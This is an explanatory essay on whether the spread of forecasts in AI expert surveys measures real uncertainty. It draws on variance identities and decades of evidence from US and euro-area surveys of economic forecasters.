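# Does disagreement in AI expert surveys measure real uncertainty about AI progress?

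## Disagreement, stated uncertainty and error

Surveys of AI experts ask people who build or study AI to forecast quantities such as test scores, investment and the year in which machines will be able to do some task. The forecasts usually differ widely, and readers commonly treat the spread as a measure of how uncertain the future is. Economists have argued since the early 1980s over whether the spread of their own forecasts can be read this way. Until recently there was little to check this reading against for AI, because few of the forecasts had reached their target dates, but as of late 2026 a fair number have.

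*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a typical case of disagreement from the monthly survey of the same name (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. The survey asked computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers what share of 2040 sales revenue from newly approved US drugs would come from drugs that AI methods had helped to discover. The median answer was 25%, but a quarter of the experts said 10% or less and another quarter said 50% or more.

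*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, treats disagreement between experts as a sign of uncertainty when it says that "forecast uncertainty was reflected in the variance between experts". Its example is another LEAP question, on whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

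The variance between experts correctly describes how much the panel disagreed, but it fails as a measure of uncertainty in simple cases. If every expert had answered 50% to a yes-or-no question, the variance would have been zero even though each of them was as unsure as possible. It would have been close to its maximum if half had answered 1% and the other half 99%, although the experts would have been nearly certain of their answers.

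There are reasons to treat disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. It is sensible, up to a point, to think that if well-informed people disagree, the evidence probably doesn't settle the matter. Most surveys also collect only one number per person, so researchers who need a measure of uncertainty use the disagreement between respondents. *Surveys of Professionals* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022) describes this as common practice in economics. Graphs can add to the confusion. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends a plot that shades the central 50% of the experts' individual probability curves, and the shading looks just like a confidence band around an estimate. Murphy and colleagues warn under a similar chart that "these series are not confidence intervals". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more careful than most. It mentions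 expert disagreement about the timing of advances and the uncertainty of trend forecasts in the same paragraph, without equating them.

### Definitions

*Disagreement*, or *spread*, is how far apart people's central forecasts of the same quantity are. A central forecast is a person's single best guess. In LEAP it is the person's median, the value they think the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. The usual measures of spread are the standard deviation and the *interquartile range*, which covers the middle half of the answers. On the drug question, the interquartile range ran from 10% to 50%.

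*Stated uncertainty* is how wide a range one person gives around their own central forecast. A survey has to ask for it separately, either through percentiles or through a *density forecast*, which assigns probabilities to a whole set of possible values. LEAP asked for percentiles. On the drug question, the median 25th percentile across experts was 10% and the median 75th percentile was 43%, so a typical expert left a 50% chance that the outcome would fall outside that range. The range across experts' central forecasts was similar, which makes the two easy to confuse, but they need not match.

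A forecast about dates shows the difference between disagreement and stated uncertainty more clearly. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a commercial system that beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a limited cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The 26-year range between those last two dates reflects a typical expert's own uncertainty, and would remain even if everyone on the panel had given identical answers.

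The *consensus* is the median or mean of all the central forecasts, and the *consensus error* is the distance between the consensus and the actual outcome. The consensus error can be calculated only for a *resolved question*, one whose answer is known. For the drug question, it can't be calculated until the 2040s.

Any of these quantities can be large while another is small. The table shows three invented panels of three forecasters, who each predict an AI system's score, from 0 to 100, on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems). Within each panel, all forecasters state the same standard deviation, and every panel's consensus is 50.

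| Central forecasts | Outcome | Disagreement (standard deviation of the forecasts) | Stated uncertainty (each person's standard deviation) | Consensus error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49, 50, 51 | 80 | 0.8 | 3 | 30 |
| 49, 50, 51 | 52 | 0.8 | 20 | 2 |
| 20, 50, 80 | 50 | 24.5 | 3 | 0 |

Each of these panels is plausible. In *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, Zarnowitz and Lambros (1983) drew diagrams of all four combinations of strong or weak agreement with high or low uncertainty. They also explained how forecasters can agree closely about something that none of them is sure of. Forecasters use the same public data and similar models, talk to each other, and read each other's predictions. When little can be known, many also prefer to stay near the consensus rather than risk being wrong alone. But Zarnowitz and Lambros saw that greater uncertainty might instead push forecasts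 apart. The two effects could both occur and partly cancel, so we can't tell by reasoning alone whether spread and uncertainty should rise together.

Spread is even more weakly related to error. A surprise that affects all forecasters alike, which economists call an aggregate shock, adds a *shared error* to every forecast without changing the spread. The spread reflects only differences between people, such as *individual error*, the part of a forecast error that is specific to one person and tends to cancel out in an average.

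### The variance of a pooled forecast

There is an exact relation between disagreement and stated uncertainty. Pick one forecaster at random, then draw a value at random from that person's probability distribution. The distribution of values that this procedure produces is the pooled forecast. Its variance obeys the law of total variance: the variance of the pooled forecast equals the average variance within persons plus the variance between persons. For $N$ forecasters with means $m_i$ and standard deviations $\sigma_i$, and with $\bar m$ as the average of the means,

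$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{pooled})=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i^2+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(m_i-\bar m)^2 .$$

Take three forecasters with central forecasts of 40, 50 and 60 on a benchmark, each with a standard deviation of 15. The variance within persons is 15², or 225, for all of them. The central forecasts lie 10, 0 and 10 points from their mean, so the variance between persons is (100 + 0 + 100) / 3, or 66.7. The pooled variance is 291.7, which makes a standard deviation of about 17. (The sum has to be divided by three here. Dividing by two, as people often do for a small sample, gives 100 and the identity no longer holds.)

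Disagreement supplies 23% of that total. Anyone who saw only the three central forecasts would compute a standard deviation of 8.2 and underestimate the panel's uncertainty by about half. Disagreement can also make individual forecasters seem less sure than they are. If the forecasts are 20, 50 and 80 and each forecaster has a standard deviation of 5, the variance is 25 within forecasters and 600 between them. Disagreement then makes up 96% of the total variance, even though each forecaster is fairly confident.

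Researchers disagree about which of these numbers measures uncertainty. Clements and colleagues, who present the formula that the economist Kenneth Wallis derived for surveys in 2005, argue that the pooled variance should not count as a measure of the forecasters' uncertainty because it includes their disagreement. Murphy and colleagues, who pool the LEAP forecasts in a similar way, treat the result as the full distribution of outcomes that the average expert predicts. An economist who wants to know how uncertain forecasters feel should leave disagreement out, but a minister who has ten advisers and doesn't know which of them to trust has good reason to include it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) uses a variance decomposition to trace experts' disagreement mainly to their beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less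 to their beliefs about how fast AI will progress.

The formula includes only the panel's beliefs, not the outcome, so it holds exactly even if the panel's members know nothing about the subject.

### The diversity prediction theorem

The outcome does appear in a second identity, which the social scientist Scott Page named the diversity prediction theorem. Here the consensus has to be the mean. The squared consensus error equals the average squared individual error minus the variance of the forecasts. With $\theta$ for the outcome,

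$$(\bar m-\theta)^2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(m_i-\theta)^2-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(m_i-\bar m)^2 .$$

In the proof, each person's error is the difference between their forecast and the mean forecast, plus the difference between the mean forecast and the outcome. Squaring this sum and averaging over people eliminates the cross term, because the differences from the mean add up to zero.

The last term is the same variance between persons as in the law of total variance, except that it is subtracted here and added there. I suspect that readers who see only the law of total variance conclude that disagreement *is* uncertainty, while those who see only this formula conclude that disagreement protects a group from error.

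How much forecasters disagree does not determine how far off their consensus is. Forecasts of 40, 50 and 60 have a mean of 50, and so do forecasts of 20, 50 and 80. If the outcome is 80, both means are 30 points off, though the standard deviation of the second set is three times as large.

| Forecasts | Average squared individual error | Variance of the forecasts | Squared consensus error |
|---|---|---|---|
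| 40, 50, 60 | 966.7 | 66.7 | 900 |
| 20, 50, 80 | 1,500 | 600 | 900 |

Widening the spread added 533.3 to both the variance and the average individual error, so the consensus error did not change. Diversity lowers the consensus error only if the average individual error stays the same, and spreading the forecasts out generally changes that error too.

The identity also does not make a wide spread a sign that the consensus is wrong. If the outcome were 50 instead, both sets would have a consensus error of zero. The variance of the forecasts is fixed when the survey closes, but the errors depend on the outcome. Because the identity holds for every possible outcome, it cannot show which outcomes are more likely.

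The theorem supports a more modest conclusion, that the squared error of the mean is never larger than the average squared error of the individuals, because a variance is never negative. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) concludes that, in expectation, going with the average answer beats picking one person's answer at random. Averaging keeps this advantage under many other measures of distance, as long as they are strictly convex, meaning roughly that each extra point of error adds more to the distance than the last. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* points out that the theorem is the bias-variance decomposition from statistics with its terms rearranged, and objects to drawing lessons from it about how far to defer to other people's opinions.

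### The test

No mathematical identity connects spread with consensus error, so any connection has to be shown with evidence. The test is whether, over many resolved questions, the consensus error was larger where the spread was larger, and whether it was about the size that the spread implies.

"The size that the spread implies" is the size of error we would expect if the scatter of central forecasts fairly represented the uncertainty. The outcome would then behave like one more forecast drawn from the same scatter. It would fall inside the interquartile range about half the time, and the squared consensus error would on average be close to the variance of the forecasts. In the example with an outcome of 80, the consensus error of 30 is 3.7 standard deviations for the forecasts 40, 50 and 60, which would be very surprising, and 1.2 standard deviations for 20, 50 and 80, which would be unremarkable.

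A set of surveys can pass one part and fail the other. If errors were always five times the spread, the spread would rank the questions perfectly by size of error but greatly understate how large the errors were. The spread could also match the errors on average but be unrelated to them from question to question, in which case it wouldn't help distinguish a risky forecast from a safe one.

Stated uncertainty can be tested the same way, and the standard is stricter because forecasters commit themselves to it. An *80% interval* is a range that a forecaster believes has an 80% chance of containing the outcome. *Coverage* is the fraction of stated intervals that did contain it, which should be near 80% over many questions. Economists make a related comparison between the uncertainty forecasters stated beforehand and the typical size of their later errors. Some AI surveys also include *superforecasters*,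 people who were very accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, whose answers allow a separate check.

One question can't show whether the spread of expert forecasts matched the true uncertainty. If the true uncertainty about a benchmark score follows a bell curve around the consensus with a standard deviation of 15 points, the outcome will fall within 5 points of the consensus about 26% of the time, compared with about 68% if the standard deviation is 5. An outcome close to the consensus is therefore weak evidence about which standard deviation was right, and when experts disagree widely but their consensus proves accurate, the accuracy may be luck. Even a long list of questions can provide less evidence than its length suggests, because the outcomes may share a cause. If one unexpectedly strong model beats the forecasts on ten benchmarks in the same month, those results are closer to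 one independent surprise than to ten.

Sarma and colleagues complain that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to test calibration, which means checking stated probabilities against results. This is clearly true of forecasts about AGI. Narrower questions about benchmark scores, computing power and revenue resolve much sooner, so the calibration test has to rely on them.

Those questions use different units, so their errors need to be put on a common scale. An error of 30 is large for a benchmark score in percent or an arrival date in years, but small for yearly AI investment in billions of dollars. Raw numbers would also create a spurious correlation between spread and error. An investment question would have both the widest spread and the largest error simply because its figures run into the hundreds, and restating them in millions of dollars would make the correlation look almost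 perfect.

The natural remedy is to divide both spread and error by the same number, chosen independently of the forecasts, such as the quantity's value at the time of the survey or its usual yearly change. For quantities that grow by multiples, ratios work better than differences. Benchmark scores pose another problem because they cannot exceed 100%, so a consensus forecast of 95% can be at most five points too low, however little the forecasters knew.

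Dividing the error by the spread shows how large errors are relative to the spread, but it cannot also show whether errors grow with the spread, because the spread is already part of the measure. Clements and colleagues describe another way to scale errors, from the economists D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan, which divides each forecaster's error by the typical error of everyone in the same survey round. This allows a fair comparison between forecasters who took part in calm years and those who took part in turbulent ones. It would not work here, because it gives every round the same typical error and so removes the differences between questions that need to be explained.

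## American economic forecasters: what the spread leaves out

Testing whether spread can stand in for uncertainty requires a survey in which the same people give a central forecast and say how unsure they are of it. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected both every quarter since late 1968. Its anonymous forecasters, who work in business and finance, predict inflation, output and other economic quantities, and researchers can check their answers against official statistics within a year or two. In the 1980s Zarnowitz and Lambros knew of no other survey that regularly recorded uncertainty in numbers.

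### How the survey works

Victor Zarnowitz and others at the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research started the survey, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990. It had around 60 respondents at first, a low of 14 in 1990 and about 30 afterwards, according to Giordani and Söderlind's *Inflation Forecast Uncertainty* (2000).

For the density forecast, respondents see a list of intervals for the inflation rate, such as 5.0 to 5.9% and 6.0 to 6.9%, and divide 100 points of probability among them. If someone puts 20 points on the 5% interval, 60 on the 6% interval and 20 on the 7% interval, their forecast has a mean of about 6.5% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. The standard deviation is the person's stated uncertainty, and it can be compared directly with the spread of the point forecasts because both have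 the same unit and refer to the same target.

The stated ranges are rough. In *Uncertainty and Disagreement in Economic Forecasting*, D'Amico and Orphanides (2008) found that from 1992 on, when the target was one quarter away, almost 60% of respondents put all their probability into one or two intervals. Nearly 80% of the two-interval answers were in multiples of 10. We can't tell from such rounded answers whether a person's uncertainty was small or very small. The answers from 1981 to 1991 are rougher still, because the intervals were two percentage points wide instead of one.

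A further complication is that the forecast horizon shrinks from one quarterly survey to the next, because respondents forecast the average price level of a calendar year relative to the previous year's average. By the third-quarter survey, official figures for half of the year are already out.

### The first comparison

Zarnowitz and Lambros first reported their comparison in 1983 and expanded it in a journal article in 1987. They used the 51 surveys from late 1968 to mid-1981. They concentrated on the 80 of the 192 respondents who had answered at least 12 times, though including the others hardly changed the averages. The two quantities were the growth of gross national product (GNP) in current dollars and the rise in the GNP deflator, a broad measure of inflation.

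Zarnowitz and Lambros first had to put the two kinds of forecast into the same form. The point forecasts were levels for each quarter, so they combined them into annual figures, filled in official data for the quarters already past, and calculated the percentage change from the previous year. From each density forecast they calculated a mean and a standard deviation, treating the probability within an interval as evenly spread. This gave 3,378 matched pairs of forecasts. The point forecasts lie close to the means of the density forecasts, so the spread and the stated uncertainty describe the same beliefs. But about one in four of the regular respondents had gaps of more than a percentage point in at least a fifth of their forecasts.

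The table shows averages for 1969 to 1981, in percentage points. Disagreement is the standard deviation of the point forecasts, and stated uncertainty is the average of the individual standard deviations. The consensus is the mean point forecast, and its typical error is the root mean square error, calculated from the mean and standard deviation that Zarnowitz and Lambros report for its errors.

| Quantity | Time of survey | Disagreement | Stated uncertainty | Typical consensus error |
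|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Fourth quarter of the year before | 0.70 | 0.86 | 1.9 |
| Inflation | First quarter | 0.68 | 0.90 | 1.3 |
| Inflation | Second quarter | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.9 |
| Inflation | Third quarter | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| GNP growth | Fourth quarter of the year before | 1.14 | 0.98 | 1.2 |
| GNP growth | First quarter | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.2 |
| GNP growth | Second quarter | 0.63 | 0.91 | 1.3 |
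| GNP growth | Third quarter | 0.39 | 0.81 | 1.4 |

Stated uncertainty was larger than disagreement in every row except one, and for inflation it was larger in 40 of the 46 surveys. The gap was widest at the shortest horizon, where disagreement was about half as large as stated uncertainty. Disagreement also varied much more from year to year than stated uncertainty did. Zarnowitz and Lambros doubted that real uncertainty about a large, slow-moving economy could change so erratically, and concluded that disagreement probably understates uncertainty and may exaggerate its changes.

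For inflation, the errors in the last column were between 1.5 and 2.7 times as large as the disagreement. They would be about the same size if the spread were a fair measure of uncertainty. For GNP, disagreement fell by two thirds as the year went on, but the consensus did not become any more accurate. Revised statistics may explain part of this. All forecasters start from the same preliminary figures, and when statisticians later change them, every forecast is off in the same direction. The ratios are rough because each row covers only 10 to 13 years, and those years include two oil shocks.

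There is some doubt about the result for short horizons. Giordani and Söderlind used only the first-quarter surveys because they found indications that, before the second half of 1981, the horizon of the probability question did not change properly from quarter to quarter. If some third-quarter respondents were answering about a longer period, their stated uncertainty would be too large for the comparison. In the first-quarter rows, the understatement is smaller but still present (0.68 against 0.90 for inflation, and 0.90 against 0.98 for GNP growth). The close match between point forecasts and density means at every horizon is evidence against widespread confusion about the period.

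Disagreement could be a useful proxy for uncertainty even if it is too small, as long as the two rose and fell together, but the early evidence on this was mixed. At single forecast horizons, the correlation over time between disagreement and average stated uncertainty ranged from −0.28 to 0.76. With all horizons together, it was 0.53 for inflation and 0.71 for GNP growth, partly because both measures tend to be larger when the target is further away. In the fitted lines, a rise of one percentage point in disagreement went with a rise of only about 0.2 points in stated uncertainty, and a panel in complete agreement would still have stated uncertainty of roughly 0.75 points.

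Zarnowitz and Lambros found better support for using disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty in another survey. The newspaper columnist Joseph Livingston polled economists twice a year, for point forecasts only, and many studies of inflation uncertainty had used the spread of those forecasts. Over 13 years, this spread had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the stated uncertainty of the professional forecasters, a different group. Oddly, it tracked the professional forecasters' uncertainty better than their own disagreement did. Zarnowitz and Lambros suggest that this is partly because Livingston's survey had no very short horizons, and they warn that the sample is small.

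In later data, disagreement is still a weak guide to forecasters' uncertainty. D'Amico and Orphanides extended the series to early 2006 and corrected for rounding by treating the uncertainty of people who used only one or two intervals as small but unknown. They found a correlation of about 0.4 between disagreement and average stated uncertainty for inflation. In roughly the last ten years of their sample, disagreement was lower than before, while stated uncertainty was about the same as in the survey's early years. Looking only at disagreement would therefore have wrongly suggested that forecasters were surer than ever about inflation.

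### Shared and individual error

Why the spread falls short became clearer with Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, who start from what forecast errors consist of. Let $A$ be the outcome and $F_i$ the forecast of person $i$. The error $e_i$ has a shared part $\lambda$ and an individual part $\varepsilon_i$:

$$e_i = A-F_i=\lambda+\varepsilon_i .$$

An oil embargo that nobody foresaw would add to the shared part, while one forecaster's unusual model or misread statistic would add to the individual part. In the simplest version, we assume that both parts average zero and are unrelated to each other, and that different people's individual parts are unrelated and have the same variance. The variance of the shared part is $\sigma_\lambda^2$, and the variance of the individual part is $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$.

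The uncertainty of a typical forecaster is the variance of that person's error. Because the two parts are unrelated, their variances add:

$$\operatorname{Var}(e_i)=\sigma_\lambda^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2 .$$

Now take the difference between two people's forecasts. The outcome is the same for both, and so is the shared part of the error, so both drop out:

$$F_j-F_i=e_i-e_j=\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_j .$$

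Only individual errors are left. The same holds for the differences among any number of people, so the variance of the forecasts is on average equal to $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ (if the sum of squares is divided by $N-1$). Call this variance $D$, for disagreement. Putting it into the equation for a typical forecaster gives the result:

$$\operatorname{Var}(e_i)=D+\sigma_\lambda^2 .$$

A typical forecaster's uncertainty is the disagreement among forecasters plus the variance of the error they share. Disagreement can't include that variance, however large the panel. Forecasters must estimate it in advance, so Lahiri and Sheng describe it as the perceived variability of future aggregate shocks.

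This formula resembles the law of total variance for a pooled forecast, but that law adds disagreement to the average stated uncertainty, while this formula treats disagreement as already part of it. The difference depends on what forecasters include in their ranges. If they widen their ranges because their own models may be wrong, adding disagreement counts individual error twice, as Giordani and Söderlind point out. If they allow only for shared surprises, their ranges are too narrow, and adding disagreement corrects them.

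Lahiri and Sheng tested their result on density forecasts from the US survey and report direct support for it. They conclude that how well disagreement works as a proxy for uncertainty depends on two things, the first of which is the stability of the forecasting environment. If $\sigma_\lambda^2$ hardly changes over time, uncertainty is disagreement plus a constant, so the two rise and fall together, although disagreement is always lower. If a turbulent decade follows a calm one, $\sigma_\lambda^2$ jumps, but disagreement may not change.

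The forecast horizon also affects how well disagreement measures uncertainty. Each extra month before the outcome leaves room for another shared surprise, so the variance of shared surprises, $\sigma_\lambda^2$, should grow with the horizon. If individual differences grow at a different rate, the share of uncertainty that disagreement captures changes with the horizon. A spread that is nearly adequate for forecasts of next quarter may be far too small for forecasts of next year. In general, disagreement is a better proxy when shared surprises have had little time to build up relative to individual differences.

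The averages from the 1970s do not fit this pattern neatly. Subtracting squared disagreement from squared stated uncertainty gives a rough estimate of the shared variance that forecasters had in mind. For inflation, the implied shared standard deviation was about 0.7 points in the third-quarter surveys and about 0.5 points in the surveys from the end of the previous year, though it should have been larger at the longer horizon. The actual consensus errors were about 0.5 points at the short horizon and 1.9 at the long one. So forecasters seem to have been a little too cautious when the target was near and much too confident when it was far away. Some of the excess caution may come from a misreading that Giordani and Söderlind admit they also made for a time. The question was about the average for the whole year, which is no longer very uncertain by September, but people may have thought of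 the price rise during the year, which still is.

A single year's error is weak evidence of how large the shared variance was, so Lahiri and Sheng favour statistical models that estimate the current size of shared shocks from the volatility of earlier ones.

### The error of a consensus

So far the formula has been about one typical forecaster, but people who cite an expert survey usually quote the median or the mean. Dividing error into shared and individual parts has a more troubling implication for the mean.

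When $N$ forecasts are averaged, their errors are averaged too. The shared part is the same in each error and survives unchanged. The individual parts are unrelated to each other and tend to cancel, so the variance of their average is only $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/N$. With $\bar F$ for the mean forecast,

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-\bar F)=\sigma_\lambda^2+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{N}.$$

If 100 forecasters have a shared error with a standard deviation of 10, and each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5, then one forecaster's total error has a variance of 100 + 25 = 125, or a standard deviation of 11.2. The error of the consensus has a variance of 100 + 25/100 = 100.25, or a standard deviation of 10.01. The forecasts differ from one another with a standard deviation of only 5, so someone who used that spread to estimate the consensus error would expect it to be about half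 its typical size.

The next table changes the two parts one at a time.

| Shared standard deviation | Individual standard deviation (the spread) | Typical error of one forecaster | Typical error of a consensus of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 11.2 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 5 | 20.6 | 20.0 |

Each forecaster's error has a part that all forecasters share and a part that differs between them. The spread measures only the part that differs, and averaging a large panel's forecasts removes nearly all of it. If the spread doubles, individual forecasters become noticeably less accurate, but the consensus error barely changes. The consensus error doubles if the shared part doubles, even though the spread stays the same. The spread can therefore predict the consensus error only if the two parts rise and fall together, so that questions on which forecasters differ more also have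 larger shared errors.

In a stable environment, disagreement is a good proxy for a typical forecaster's uncertainty but a poor predictor of the size of the consensus error. If the shared part of forecasters' errors has the same variance every year, all the changes in a typical forecaster's uncertainty come from disagreement, so disagreement tracks them perfectly. But the consensus error then has practically the same expected size every year, however much forecasters disagree. Much of the economic literature is about whether disagreement tracks stated uncertainty, and evidence that it does would not settle whether it predicts errors.

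Giordani and Söderlind reach the same formula but solve it for the error of the consensus. In their model, the error variance of a combined forecast from a very large panel equals the variance of an individual's error minus the disagreement. So if a typical forecaster's error variance stays at 125 while disagreement rises from 25 to 75, the variance of the consensus error falls from 100 to 50. In that case, more disagreement means a more accurate consensus, because more of each person's error cancels out when the forecasts are combined.

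The cancelling depends on individual errors being unrelated. Suppose the 100 forecasters form two camps of 50, each camp uses a single model, and everyone in a camp makes the same individual error. There are then only two independent individual errors, and the variance of the consensus error is 100 + 25/2 = 112.5. Even in this extreme case, the standard deviation is 10.6, not far above the 10 that the shared error produces alone. Camps matter more when the shared error is small. A lasting bias that most of the panel has in common also survives averaging, just as a shared surprise does.

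Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2021), in *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity*, prove a version of the formula for consensus error that allows forecasters to differ in accuracy and have small, fading biases. They nonetheless argue that a policymaker should attach to the consensus the larger uncertainty of a typical forecaster, which in the example is 11.2 instead of 10.0. One reason is that disagreement among experts ought to make a policymaker more cautious. Another is that statisticians who average over several models routinely count the differences between the models as part of the uncertainty.

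The question matters in practice because members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee judge the uncertainty of their projections against a benchmark built from several forecasters' past errors. Lahiri and colleagues show that the usual formula for this benchmark gives too low a figure when some forecasters are much less accurate than others. Their larger figure is appropriate for someone who will rely on one forecaster but doesn't know which. It overstates the likely error of the average forecast by exactly the amount of individual error that averaging removes.

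### Why the two parts might move together

Economists who defend disagreement as a proxy can accept all of this, because the algebra allows shared and individual errors to grow at the same time. Zarnowitz and Lambros describe one way this might happen. After a run of bad forecasts, people trust their models less and state wider ranges, and they also revise in different directions, so disagreement grows. Economic signals also conflict in turbulent times, and people read them differently. A period of large shared surprises could therefore also be a period of wide disagreement. But forecasters also tend to stay close to the crowd when little is known, which would reduce disagreement.

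The first evidence came from Livingston's survey, in which Bomberger and Frazer reported in 1981 that the size of past errors explained 77% of the variation in the spread of inflation forecasts. Zarnowitz and Lambros thought this suggestive but inconclusive, because past errors are only one source of uncertainty, and news about policy or oil supplies can matter as much. Successive errors in the survey also resembled each other, which alone could produce much of the association.

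Bomberger (1996), in *Disagreement as a Measure of Uncertainty*, compared disagreement with later forecast errors instead of past ones. Using Livingston forecasts from 1946 to 1994, he found that the errors that followed had a much larger variance when forecasters had disagreed more. Disagreement also predicted this variance better than an ARCH model, the standard statistical tool for the purpose, which relies on the size of recent errors. This is close to the relation that the formula for consensus error leaves open. If the result holds, shared surprises were larger when economists disagreed more.

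Rich and Butler (1998), in a comment also titled *Disagreement as a Measure of Uncertainty*, objected to the statistical method. Livingston's economists answered every six months, but their forecasts effectively covered 8 or 14 months, so consecutive forecasts overlapped. An oil shock in the overlap affects both forecast errors, and a method that treats the errors as independent counts the shock twice. Rich and Butler used an estimation method that allows for the overlap. Once they accounted for the size of recent errors, disagreement no longer added significant information about inflation uncertainty.

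Rich and Butler's result means that an economist who already knows how large recent errors have been gains little from looking at the spread. It does not show that disagreement and later errors are unrelated. Readers of a new survey have no recent errors to look at, and the result leaves open whether the spread could help them.

Giordani and Söderlind give other reasons, both theoretical and empirical, for calling disagreement a good proxy for inflation uncertainty. In their theoretical argument, traders who think high inflation is likely will pay more for assets that do well in that case, and under simple assumptions the price reflects an average of all traders' probabilities. The uncertainty that matters for prices is then the variance of the pooled forecast, which includes disagreement. They also compare someone reading conflicting forecasts to a patient who has received two different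 diagnoses.

In the first-quarter surveys from 1969 to 1999, they found that disagreement had a correlation of 0.85 with the standard deviation of the pooled forecast. Part of this correlation is built in, because disagreement is one of the two components of the pooled variance. Disagreement had a correlation of 0.46 with the stated uncertainty of the median forecaster. D'Amico and Orphanides found about 0.4 with much the same data and called disagreement a weak proxy. The two pairs of economists agree fairly well on the facts, but their verdicts differ because only one pair counts disagreement as part of the uncertainty it is supposed to measure. Later studies have continued the comparison, including Krueger and Nolte (2016), *Disagreement versus uncertainty*, and Rich and Tracy (2017), *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction*, which uses a similar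 survey by the European Central Bank.

Giordani and Söderlind also found no support among individual forecasters for the idea that disagreement reflects uncertainty. Forecasters whose central forecast was far from the median were no less certain than the others. The average correlation between distance from the median and stated uncertainty was 0.02.

They also tested each measure of uncertainty against actual inflation. They used it to draw a band around each year's mean forecast that was meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time. Bands based on the pooled standard deviation contained the outcome in 90% of the years, compared with 81% for the median forecaster's stated uncertainty and 55% for disagreement alone.

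The success of the pooled bands supports counting disagreement and suggests that individual forecasters were too sure of themselves. But disagreement alone did poorly. Its 90% bands caught only 55% of outcomes, which means, if errors follow a bell curve, that the standard deviation was less than half as large as it should have been. Some of the shortfall arose because Giordani and Söderlind measured disagreement as half the distance between the 16th and 84th percentiles, which leaves out the most extreme forecasters. An ordinary standard deviation would have widened the bands by roughly a third on average, but they would still have been clearly too narrow.

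## Later economic tests: does the spread predict the error?

A forecaster's stated uncertainty is only an opinion about how large the error will be, so later studies also compare disagreement with actual errors. Some compare forecasters within a survey round to see whether those whose forecasts are far from the rest do worse. Others compare rounds to see whether forecasts miss by more when the panel is divided. Readers of an AI survey usually want to compare different questions asked at the same time, and one recent study makes a similar comparison.

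### The European Central Bank's survey

Since 1999 the European Central Bank has asked professional forecasters every quarter about inflation, economic growth and unemployment in the euro area. As in the American survey, the forecasters give a point forecast and divide probability among intervals. But some of the questions always look one year ahead, and the intervals have kept the same width, which avoids two of the problems with the American data. Rich and Tracy used the 64 rounds through 2014, with about 50 respondents in each.

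Each person's disagreement was the average distance between their point forecast and everyone else's. Someone who forecast 3% inflation when three colleagues forecast 1.5, 2 and 2.5% would have a disagreement of one percentage point. Each person's stated uncertainty was measured separately, as the interquartile range of their own probability distribution.

Disagreement explained only 1.7% of the variation in stated uncertainty for growth, 0.4% for inflation and 0.5% for unemployment. One reason for the weak link is that stated uncertainty depends more on the forecaster, who accounted for 41 to 46% of its variation, than on the survey round, which accounted for 8 to 11%. For disagreement, the round accounted for 28 to 41% and the forecaster for 7 to 10%. A forecaster in the most uncertain quarter of the panel had about a three in four chance of being there again in the next round.

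The link was stronger when Rich and Tracy measured disagreement by comparing people's whole probability distributions rather than just their point forecasts. By this measure, disagreement explained 8 to 12% of the variation in stated uncertainty. Part of this link comes from the measure itself, because an unusually wide distribution counts as disagreement even if its center matches the others.

Rich and Tracy then asked what explained the size of each person's error. The table shows how much of the variation in the point forecasts' absolute errors each factor explained, as a share. The shares for the survey round are the total explained variation minus the other rows.

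| Factor | Growth | Inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey round | 90.9% | 80.0% | 72.5% |
| Person's stated uncertainty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Person's disagreement with the others | 0.3% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| Who the person was | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

Errors depended overwhelmingly on when people made the forecast. Nearly everyone was far off in some calendar quarters and close in others, as would happen if forecasters shared a large error.

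Within a survey round, people who disagreed more with their colleagues made larger errors. One extra point of disagreement was associated with an error that was 0.37 points larger for growth, 0.66 for inflation and 0.61 for unemployment. This is partly arithmetic. If the consensus and the outcome are both 2, a forecast of 3 is off by 1, its distance from the consensus. If the outcome is 6 instead, forecasts of 1 and 3 are off by 5 and 3, an average of 4, which is the same as the consensus error. Disagreement therefore increases the average error mainly when the consensus is close to the outcome. This may be why the effect was weakest for growth, where errors depended most on the survey round.

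These regressions can't show whether the panel as a whole did worse in rounds with more disagreement, because they remove all differences between rounds before measuring the effect of disagreement.

In *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement* (2018; journal version 2021), Rich and Tracy extended the sample to 75 rounds. They tested whether disagreement is a better proxy for uncertainty in stable times, as Lahiri and Sheng's theory implies, by comparing the calm years before 2008 with the more volatile years after 2009. Disagreement between point forecasts explained at most 0.6% of the variation in stated uncertainty in either period.

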